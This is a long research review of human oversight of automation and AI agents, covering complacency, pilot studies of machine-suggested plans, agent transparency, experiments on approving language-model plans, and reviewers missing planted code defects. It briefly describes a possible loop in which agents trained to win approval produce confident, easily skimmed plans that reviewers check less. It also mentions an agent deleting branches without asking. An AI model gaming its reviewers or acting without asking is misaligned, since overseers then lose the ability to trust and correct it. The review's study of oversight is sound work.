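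Economists and psychologists have built related models. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, asked why so many people were unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In their model, people can process only a limited amount of information when they plan for different situations, so they end up unprepared for unlikely ones. A demonstration by the Cognitive Dynamics Lab applies the idea to looking up information during another task. The best amount of checking rises with uncertainty and the loss from a wrong answer, and falls as each look takes longer. Chebolu, Dayan and Lloyd, in *Vigilance, arousal, and acetylcholine*, treat paying attention as an action with benefits and drawbacks. If they are right, some of what looks like fading attention is people saving effort they expect would be wasted.

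Such models describe what a person with certain goals and limits would do, and experiments so far show that people partly behave that way. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when rewards were equal. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Higher stakes can improve the search for rare errors, but they may not fully overcome the habit of expecting no errors.

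### The Moray and Inagaki objection

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault doesn't prove complacency. A person who supervises several displays can look at only one at a time. If one display almost never shows a fault and another needs attention every few seconds, the best schedule includes few looks at the first, so a person who follows it perfectly will still miss some faults. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that the person looked less often than the best schedule requires.

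Under this standard, many apparent failures of review don't count as complacency. The reviewer who skips a $2 check that could prevent a $200 loss, and then misses an error, has not been complacent. The same is true of the administrator who reads only two steps of a familiar plan, if reading all of it really wouldn't be worth the effort.

Researchers have responded by measuring checking directly. They can record which readings or files a person opens before accepting a machine's diagnosis and compare these with the information needed to verify it, so they don't have to infer carelessness from a bad outcome. But complete verification is a stricter standard than optimal checking because it ignores the time and effort of opening every file, so someone who falls short of it could still be behaving sensibly.

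*A SAMPLING MODEL TO ASCERTAIN AUTOMATION-INDUCED COMPLACENCY IN MULTI-TASK ENVIRONMENTS* meets Moray and Inagaki's demand for an explicit standard more directly, by calculating the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had a higher penalty than the optimum, which suggests that they used their attention inefficiently. This result depends on the penalties in the model, and other penalties could produce a different optimum.

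The objection is weaker for plan review than for watching dials, because a plan doesn't change while the reviewer reads it. Reading step six doesn't mean missing something in step seven. Checking still takes the reviewer's time, and the cost-of-checking rule can replace a viewing schedule as the standard. Someone then has to decide whose losses count, because a reviewer who checks as much as their own interests justify may still check far less than the customers' interests require.

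### Loss of practice and knowledge

The cost-of-checking rule treats d, the chance that a check finds the error, as fixed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect d to fall. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with whatever the designers couldn't automate, often monitoring the system and stepping in when it fails. People who no longer do the routine work lose practice in the skills they would need during a failure. Monitoring is also exhausting, and Bainbridge cited Mackworth's research to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep it up for long. She concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

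An administrator loses knowledge of her own system in this way, as well as general skill. When she cleaned the disk by hand every month, she would have known which folder held the database export and probably why it was there. After two years of approving an agent's clean-ups, she may still know what `rm -r` does but not what the folder is for. More time and fewer distractions would help her only if she used them to look inside the folder.

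*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to agents get less practice in looking for evidence, doubting conclusions and comparing alternatives, all of which they need to review the agent's work. Beginners may never acquire these skills. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests.

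Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop between reviewers and the systems they review. A tired reviewer approves a plan quickly, and the developer records the approval as a success. If the developer then trains the agent to win approval, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then check these plans less thoroughly, so their approvals become even poorer evidence of quality. This can happen unintentionally if developers reward any approval, even though they want careful approval of correct work.

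Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Some of it is developers' own accounts of tedious review and fading concentration. Some is about other activities. One early finding, for example, is that people had reduced brain connectivity while writing essays with an LLM. None of this shows that reviewers of agents' plans catch fewer errors after a year. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop only as potential, and they call for more research on cognitive decline among people who use agents at work.

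Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The difference between evaluating results and authorising actions is real, but it doesn't show that adaptation is impossible. Reviewers might learn which parts of a plan deserve attention, just as experienced editors learn where to look for mistakes. Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that reviewers need the same weakened skills to use an explanation.

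Loss of skill also changes the result of the cost-of-checking rule. Suppose the administrator's chance of finding an error falls from 60% to 20%, and a check now takes $5 of her time because the system has become unfamiliar. With a 1% error rate and a possible loss of $2,000, the value of a check falls from $12 to $4, so under the rule she should now skip it. Yet earlier skipping may be partly why her skill declined. The rule includes only a check's benefit to the current plan and leaves out its value as practice, so a series of sensible decisions to skip can leave a company with nobody able to review an important plan.

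### Where the predictions differ

These explanations can all apply to the same reviewer at the same time, but they imply different results when only one condition changes.

| Change | If rarity causes the misses | If competing tasks do | If the cost of checking does | If lost skill does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans become more common | Catch rate rises | Little change until the reviewer notices a failure | Catch rate rises once the reviewer knows | Little change |
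| The reviewer has no other work | Little change | Catch rate rises | Catch rate may rise, because time is cheaper | Little change |
| The reviewer bears more of the loss | Some rise | Some rise, if the reviewer puts other work aside | Catch rate rises, mainly for high-stakes plans | Little change |
| The reviewer does the task by hand for a month | Little change | Little change | Catch rate may rise, because checks work better | Catch rate rises |

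Signal detection measures can separate some of these cases. They include d′, which measures how well a reviewer can tell good plans from bad ones. If the rarity of errors has only raised the reviewer's threshold for rejecting a plan, d′ should stay the same, and the reviewer should reject fewer good plans as well as fewer bad ones. If the reviewer's skill has declined, d′ should be lower even when the reviewer is rested, undisturbed and well paid for every error found. If the reviewer is busy with another task, d′ should also fall, but it should recover as soon as that task ends.

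Review times can also help distinguish between these explanations. A reviewer who weighs effort against risk should spend longer on a plan that touches the customer database than on one that deletes temporary files, if they can see that the stakes differ. If reviewers rush both plans equally, habit or distraction is a more likely cause. If they spend ten minutes on the database plan, open the right folder and still approve the deletion, they probably didn't understand what they were looking at.

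## Experiments with earlier automation: flight plans, routes and alarms

Pilots and military operators were approving machine-made plans decades before language models could write them. Researchers studied these reviewers in simulators, where a bad proposal could be presented on purpose and the right answer was known in advance. Many of these experiments are small, and some are more than 30 years old. But in several of them, the task is almost the same as the administrator's, which is to review a machine's proposal and then accept it or do something else.

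### Rerouting a flight around a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan four flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours. Each trained for about 90 minutes on the planning software, which drew routes over a weather map and calculated fuel use and arrival times.

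The researchers randomly divided the pilots into three groups of ten. Pilots in the sketching group drew every new route themselves, one navigation point after another. Those in the on-request group could also set limits on rain and turbulence and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic group had the same tools, but a suggested route was already on the screen when each flight began. Pilots in this group were told they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

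The computer wrongly treated weather forecasts as certain. The researchers chose the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because this flaw led the computer to suggest a bad route. It did little harm on the other three flights. The suggested route ran east, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, and a route further west was better.

The table gives the number of pilots in each group of ten who chose the computer's route or, on the second flight, went in the same direction around the storm. Pilots in the sketching group never saw a suggestion, so their column shows how many made the same choice unaided.

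| Flight | The computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reasonable, fairly close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Second | The most fuel-efficient direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Third | Risky, between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | Slightly faster, on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the third flight, six of the ten pilots in the automatic group rejected the bad route, a catch rate of 60%. With only ten pilots, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Layton and colleagues conclude that a system's design can induce 40% of pilots to select a poor plan. That claim is too strong, because one pilot in the sketching group chose the same route without a suggestion, so the groups differ by three pilots. If the design had no effect, two groups of ten would still differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

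The first flight is better evidence that a computer's suggestion influences people's choices. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took its path, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Both paths were acceptable, but most of the pilots who sketched stayed further from the storm. To draw the route leg by leg, they had to zoom in on the point where the shorter path turned south, close to the storm. Their comments as they worked show that they then started to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, which suggests why most stayed further away. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at a map of the whole country, saw that the line cleared the storm, and accepted it.

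The pilots who accepted the bad route to San Antonio had thought about the choice. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. Several found the better western route, rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third, and returned to the computer's eastern route. They did not appear to consider how certain the weather around that route was. At least one said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliance" a shallow label for what happened. It describes the outcome accurately, but a designer who wants to prevent that outcome needs to know that the suggestion had become the default, and that pilots returned to it whenever they found a single fault in the alternative.

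Suggestions also prevented mistakes. On the second flight, four sketching pilots went south into a headwind, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind map. On the third flight, one sketching pilot drew a detour that used 24% more fuel than the western route. People who plan by hand may notice dangers they would miss in a finished plan, but they are also bad at searching a large set of possible plans.

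*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith and colleagues (1997) conclude from the pilot and dispatcher results, in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, that a recommendation shown early affects how people assess the situation as well as which solution they pick. If so, a reviewer who reads the agent's plan before the evidence may interpret the evidence the way the plan does.

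### Consenting to a machine's next action

Under management by consent, a machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees, as with a permission prompt. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this arrangement in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances, which are instructions to change height, speed or route. Each descent contained a conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. Pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the action go ahead.

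Pilots missed some types of conflict more often than others. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines a goal conflict as one in which the instruction itself is inappropriate or impossible. An example is a clearance to "descend" to a height above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the job in an undesirable way. Pilots missed implementation conflicts particularly often, and most often when the automation did more than they expected.

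*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation that does too much. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers delete all the height restrictions stored for the approach, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to follow those restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion. Olson's explanation is that pilots of highly automated aircraft have stopped scanning all their instruments and instead check particular readings to confirm that what they expected has happened. Similarly, an administrator who checks only that the disk has more free space after a clean-up won't discover that the agent also deleted a backup.

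People can find the right information and still not take it in. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Studies that count opening a file as checking it may therefore overestimate how much checking people do.

Doing part of the work by hand seems to help people notice problems here too. In a 1999 simulator experiment that Olson describes, some pilots had a system that loaded clearances directly into the aircraft's computers. They were less likely than pilots without it to notice when a clearance told them to "descend" to a height above them, and they knew less about their current height. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to respond or did the wrong thing, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot. Bainbridge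 worried about knowledge that operators lose over years without practice, but what these pilots lacked was their current height, which they would probably have known if they had just typed in the new height themselves.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question an instruction. The effect of distrusting the automation is harder to explain, but perhaps pilots who distrusted it had used it less and so had a poorer idea of what it would do. The result gives reason to doubt that telling people to trust machines less would improve their review.

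All eight descents contained a conflict, so the experiment could not measure how often pilots wrongly reject a sound clearance, and a pilot who refused every clearance would have scored perfectly. The frequent conflicts should also have made the pilots more suspicious, yet they still missed many.

### Showing the agent's reasons

Neither the flight planner nor the cockpit systems showed the pilots the reasons for their proposals. Researchers working with the US Army later asked whether showing a machine's reasons would help people reject its mistakes.

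In her dissertation, Wright (2016) had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles driving through a simulated landscape. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, and participants accepted or rejected each one while answering messages from a commander and watching for threats. Each scenario contained six recommendations, two of them wrong. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason for it, such as fog on the planned road, and a third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report the reason came from.

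In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who saw the agent's reasons accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw none. Adding the age of the report undid much of the benefit, although the information was true and relevant. Wright attributes this to ambiguity. Someone who learns that a report of fog is an hour old has to judge whether the fog is still there, with no way to check, and accepting the recommendation is easier. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) also associates more effort with more wrong acceptances. In Wright's second experiment, the map showed information about both routes. The agent's reasons then made little difference, presumably because participants could already compare the routes, but the ambiguous detail again seemed to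 encourage acceptance.

A wrong acceptance can mean that the participant never looked at the contrary evidence, or looked at it and misread it. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes an attempt to distinguish these cases by recording participants' eye movements during the convoy task. This partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), 30 people chose between two plans for using several unmanned vehicles on each mission. An agent proposed both plans, one as its first recommendation and the other as a backup. The first recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of something the agent had not taken into account, such as the commander's intentions, so a participant who always chose it would have been right 62.5% of the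 time.

Every participant used three versions of the display. The first showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed how uncertain the agent was. Participants made better decisions as the display showed more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. They also trusted the agent more, which was helpful here because they became better at rejecting its advice when it was wrong.

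The two studies seem to conflict on whether revealing uncertainty helps. One difference is that Mercado's participants always had a second plan and some independent information to choose by, so an uncertain first recommendation gave them a reason to look at the other one. In Wright's first experiment, people who doubted a recommendation had little else to base a decision on. Loft and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, used a task similar to Mercado's and again found that people accepted and rejected advice more accurately when they saw more of the basis for it. All of these displays used short, structured facts or graphics that the experimenters had prepared and knew to be relevant. Newer studies, in which a language model writes its own explanations, need to be considered separately.

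### Silent failures and wrong advice

An agent does much of its work without asking anything, so the reviewer has to notice problems unprompted. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this kind of supervision in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In their first experiment, 24 participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The participants had to catch the faults that the system missed.

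For some participants, the system handled a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. People whose system had constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system kept switching caught about four-fifths. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, 16 people only had to supervise the gauges, and they caught nearly all of the faults the system missed, whether or not its reliability was constant. The Parasuraman and Manzey model, in which competing tasks draw attention away from a machine that seems dependable, relies heavily on this result.

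When the system's miss rate stayed constant, participants whose system missed 44% of the faults did about as badly at checking it as those whose system missed 12.5%, even though they had plenty of evidence that it failed. High reliability therefore doesn't fully explain why people stop checking. People may notice a change in a machine's behaviour more readily than consistently mediocre performance, so an agent that makes a moderate number of mistakes at a steady rate might not keep its reviewers alert.

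In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared the effects of missed alerts and wrong advice from a computer aid. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task, some with an aid that announced important events and recommended responses, and others with only the gauges. The students with the aid knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. The aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong recommendation six other times.

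The researchers call it an omission error when someone misses an event that the aid failed to announce, and a commission error when someone follows a recommendation from the aid that valid information contradicts. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, an omission rate of 41%. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Students with the aid followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time.

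The comparison with unaided students is the most useful part of this experiment. It shows that the unannounced events were easy to see, and that students with the aid missed them because they were waiting for it to announce them. Most studies of AI review have no such comparison, so they can't show whether a reviewer would have caught the same error alone. The 65% commission rate has no baseline either, because students without the aid had no advice to follow. However, it was higher than the omission rate, which fits the finding by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues that wrong advice does more damage than missing advice.

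Some authors use "commission error" and "omission error" to describe only what the person does. For Olson, a commission error is a wrong control action and an omission error is a failure to act, whatever the automation did. He writes that automation has reduced commission errors and increased omission errors. In Skitka's sense, automation makes both errors possible, because the person either waits for a prompt from the aid or follows its advice. Anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

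A user makes an omission error in Skitka's sense if they watch an agent delete a folder and don't press Esc because they assume a dangerous action would have triggered an approval prompt. Asking for approval only when an action looks risky reduces the number of prompts, but it also gives users a reason to assume that any action without a prompt is safe.

Professional experience does not reliably prevent overreliance on automation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. At one point a false message reported an engine fire, and the pilots shut down the engine even though no other indicator supported the message. About two-thirds of them later remembered at least one additional sign of fire that had not been present. Reviewers' own accounts may therefore be unreliable evidence, since a person who approved a bad plan may sincerely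 remember a check that never took place.

### The degree of automation

These experiments differ in how much of the task the machine takes over, which researchers call the degree of automation. Some systems only gather information or draw attention to it, some recommend an action, and some act unless a person objects. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine the effects of increasing the degree of automation.

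While the automation worked properly, a higher degree of it improved performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. When it failed, people who had relied on a higher degree of automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely to appear when automation went from helping a person analyse information to selecting an action. An agent takes that step when it goes from listing the largest folders on a disk to proposing which ones to delete. The researchers summarised the results mainly by statistical significance, so the results show whether performance improves or worsens but not how many more failures a reviewer would miss.

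Later experiments have not always found this trade-off. Tatasciore and colleagues (2020), in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, had students track ships in a simulated submarine control room. Some had a system that gathered and analysed information, and others had one that recommended decisions. The recommendations improved performance and lowered workload without further reducing awareness of the situation. When the researchers removed the automation late in the task, or had it start giving wrong advice, the students coped, although by the reasoning of the meta-analysis those with recommendations should have done worse.

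Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) raise a broader challenge in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They studied professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant and did not find the expected trade-off. They doubt that results from simplified laboratory tasks carry over to such work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the experiment was not a proper test of the trade-off. The dispute is unresolved, and it makes the meta-analysis a weaker guide to new settings than its 18 experiments suggest. An organisation that introduces agents can expect routine work to become easier, but it would have to test on its own tasks whether its staff then handle failures worse.

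### Differences from language-model agents

The exact catch rates from these studies are unlikely to hold for people who review AI agents, partly because bad proposals were so common in the experiments. The flight-planning computer made a poor suggestion on one flight in four, RoboLeader was wrong one time in three, and Mercado's agent was wrong three times in eight. In Olson and Sarter's experiment, every descent contained a conflict. If only one in a hundred of a good agent's commands is dangerous, the low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers will miss a larger share of the dangerous commands than these participants did of the bad proposals.

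The participants also knew roughly what an error would look like, such as a gauge drifting out of range or a route passing too close to a threat. But a plan for a server can go wrong because of a misread request, a missing step, a dangerous order of steps or a fact about the company that appears nowhere in the plan. Even experts who know a system's weakness may not foresee where it will matter. Layton and colleagues, who built the flight planner, knew that it ignored uncertainty in the forecasts and expected this to affect the third flight, but they did not predict that it would also change pilots' choices on the first.

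Training also differs, though it is hard to say which group this favors. The airline pilots were professionals doing a familiar job, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between their flying experience and their performance. Many people who approve an agent's commands have no comparable training and couldn't do the task themselves. But an administrator may know her own company's server better than any pilot could know that day's weather over Texas, and whether a plan is sound often depends on such local knowledge.

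The older machines' proposals also came without arguments. The flight planner drew an orange line on a map, and the pilot had to judge it against the surrounding weather. A language model describes its plan in fluent sentences, with words such as "old" and "temporary" that already contain a judgement. The convoy experiments show that a machine's reasons can help people reject its mistakes, but RoboLeader's reasons were a few fixed facts. Prose can omit a crucial detail without a visible gap, whereas a map with a storm missing is at least easy to compare with another map.

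In one respect, language-model agents should be easier to supervise than earlier automation. Olson attributes many failures to automation that cannot sense what its operator wants, explain its own goals, query an ambiguous instruction or warn that it is near its limits. He gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed on its way to Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had clearance to fly to a point called Rozo and entered only the letter "R", which the flight computer interpreted as a radio beacon near Bogotá, roughly 100 miles in the opposite direction. The computer could not recognise that the command made no sense, and it turned the aircraft towards the mountains. A language-model agent could ask which point the crew meant, but it may not do so. The agent in Anthropic's incident log issued the command to delete "old branches" without asking which ones its user wanted to clean up.

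## Experiments with AI agents: approving plans and commands

### Trusting and editing a written plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave people written plans from a language model. These are much closer to what the administrator sees than the line on a map that the airline pilots judged. The analysis covers 248 people from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. The agent worked in a simulation, so no real money moved.

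For each job, the agent wrote a plan of numbered main steps with smaller steps beneath them, then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer. Two of the four groups of participants could edit the plan before the agent started, and the other two could not. In one group of each pair, participants approved or corrected every action as it came up, while in the other the agent ran by itself.

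Everyone answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, and only a plan that covered every requirement with all the necessary details got a 5. They combined the answer and the rating into a score for "calibrated trust":

calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusts a plan rated 5 or distrusts a plan rated below 5, and 0 otherwise

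The average score is the share of people whose trust matched the rating. The table gives its range across the four groups. The last column shows how often the agent did the task correctly when nobody edited the plan or checked its actions.

| Job | Rating of the agent's plan | Calibrated trust | Correct results without human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Credit card repayment | 3 | 0.11–0.21 | 78% |
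| Television repair booking | 3 | 0.03–0.10 | 44% |
| Weekday alarms | 5 | 0.80–0.97 | 95% |
| Return flights | 5 | 0.82–0.90 | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 0.75–0.85 | 6% |

Most people trusted every plan, so they scored well on the sound ones and badly on the flawed ones. The average score over all six jobs was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group, about the same as the 0.50 someone would get by trusting all six plans without reading them.

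The 127 participants who could not edit the plans all judged the same ones, so their scores convert directly into the measures used for permission requests. They distrusted the flawed plans about 13% of the time (their catch rate) and the sound plans also about 13% of the time (their false rejection rate). Equal rates give a d′ of zero, which means a participant's distrust gave no information about whether the researchers had found a flaw in the plan.

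This result makes the participants look worse than it should, because the flaws were unusual. The currency plan includes both trades the user asked for, so it looks complete to an ordinary reader. But both trades are under main step two, and the agent performs only one action per main step, so it buys the euros and never sells the dollars. The repair plan ends with a step to notify the user, which the agent had no tool for, and in the sample run the agent sent the repair request twice. The card plan lacks a step to look up the full card number. Although the tutorial explained the rule of one action per step and participants could open a list of the agent's tools, spotting these flaws took knowledge of how the software worked, and common sense about money or repairs helped little.

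The score is also misleading for two of the six jobs, because people were asked about the outcome but the plan was rated on its text. With no human help, the flawed card plan still led to a correct repayment 78% of the time, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome but scored 0. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent then nearly always picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request, so people who trusted the plan scored 1 and usually got the wrong trip. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because it could not succeed unedited and between 80% and 89% of the people who had no way to edit it trusted it anyway.

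All three flawed plans were also for jobs that people in a small pilot test had rated as riskier, so the effect of the flaws can't be separated from the effect of the subject matter. Risk would normally make people warier, which would make the low scores more worrying, but nobody can check this with these six jobs.

### What editing and step-by-step approval changed

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and together they deleted 394 steps, added 183 and split 126. The currency plan needed a step to be split, and its average rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in one editing group and 2.4 in the other. The agent then completed both trades in 10% to 13% of cases, up from none.

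Meanwhile, the average ratings of the three perfect plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Some decline was inevitable, because any consequential edit to a plan with the top rating lowers it. But when the agent ran by itself, it also set the alarms correctly less often with the participants' versions (75% of cases) than with its own plan (95%). He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, so editing probably did slightly more harm than the averages suggest.

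Half of the plans in this experiment were flawed. If an agent's plans are nearly always sound, its users will have far more chances to spoil a good plan than to repair a bad one. The experiment shows that asking people to change plans isn't necessarily the cautious choice. It doesn't show when their edits would do more harm than good, since the amount of harm depends on how freely they edit.

Approving individual actions was more useful for the trip to Japan. The agent showed each proposed action, and participants could accept it, comment on it or replace it. With the plan unchanged, the share of correct trips rose from 6% to 23%. The other 77% were wrong even though participants had approved the choice of itinerary themselves or accepted its result.

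When participants couldn't edit the plan, the share of correct results for the currency trades stayed at zero even with step-by-step approval. A participant who noticed that the agent had skipped the second trade could reject or replace the proposed actions, but couldn't add one. Permission prompts have the same weakness, because they let users stop a bad action but don't appear when the agent leaves out a necessary one.

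This involvement increased participants' workload, which they rated on the NASA-TLX questionnaire after the sixth job. Those who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and had less confidence in the plans. Those who approved each action reported more effort, felt less successful and had less confidence in the execution. More doubt can be healthy when nearly half of the results are wrong, but participants' trust matched the quality of the plans no better than before, so the extra work didn't help them identify the bad plans.

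People with more experience of other automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling whether the agent had carried out the job correctly. The correlation was weak (−0.20), and it may reflect the kind of person who uses such assistants rather than anything they learned from using them.

A careful reviewer can also approve a good plan and still get a bad result, because the plan only states what the agent intends to do. In 717 cases, the final plan had the top rating, but the agent still produced a wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. Nearly half of these failures came from a wrong detail in an action, and almost as many came from the agent failing to produce a valid action. Current agents should make far fewer of these mistakes, but they can still carry out a good plan badly.

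### A randomised trial with doctors

Researchers can separate the effect of a flaw from that of the subject matter by showing the same case to different people, with and without an error in the machine's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered the protocol for such a trial in *Trust or Verify*, in which doctors reviewed diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

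Forty-four doctors in Pakistan worked on six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had deliberately put errors for three of the six cases. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and could consult their ordinary references. Three other doctors, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the reasoning based on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

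Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, the whole loss came from the other three and averaged about 28 points per case. The loss may have been even larger among participants who read a flawed recommendation, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

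Participants were randomly assigned to receive the errors, so this is firmer evidence than the comparison between alarms and currency trades. A wrong suggestion made trained professionals perform worse on cases that their colleagues mostly solved. The experiment can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because no group worked without it, or whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The paper attributes the lower scores to automation bias, but the scores establish only overreliance, because they don't show how the doctors reached their answers.

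### Why running tests did not amount to review

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded what reviewers did between receiving an agent's work and accepting it. The reviewers failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects (planted errors that passed the automatic checks). The researchers could trace where the checking stopped in each case.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code in at least one way beyond the required checks, but many of these extra checks couldn't have exposed the error. One task required a program that added up a member's approved charges, subtracted refunds and left out cancelled amounts. The agent's program left out refunds too, instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this error, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A reviewer who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would see it, because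 the program would give a total of $50 instead of zero.

Only one of 12 participants fixed the hardest defect. The program was meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but because it compared times with `<=` instead of `<`, it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven. To find the defect, a reviewer had to consider back-to-back classes or notice the wrong operator.

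| How the checking ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the required checks | 6 |
| General checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" | 23 |
| A test of a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| A result that exposed the defect, which the participant misread | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant recognised the defect through a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
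| The participant fixed the defect another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

Of the 43 failures, 29 (two-thirds) ended without any check aimed at a specific risk. One participant described running the test cases and the required checks: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." These participants took passing tests as evidence about the whole program rather than only the parts tested, despite the warning that the required checks were basic.

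Another participant did what the task required and noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the program was supposed to treat them alike. A test with mixed letters failed. Unlike the previous participant, this one asked what the existing evidence left out, which is also how a reviewer looks for missing steps in a plan.

Asking the agent to check its own code counted as a general check unless the participant said what to look for. An agent that misunderstood refunds when it wrote the program might misunderstand them again when reviewing it. A participant who asks it to test a refund equal to a charge has already done the difficult part of working out what to test.

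The share of silent defects that participants fixed nearly doubled between the first and second rounds, but they didn't check more often. They went beyond the required checks in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, so counting checks would not have shown the improvement. In the second round, they aimed checks at a relevant risk in 63% of cases, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. Once the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically reliable.

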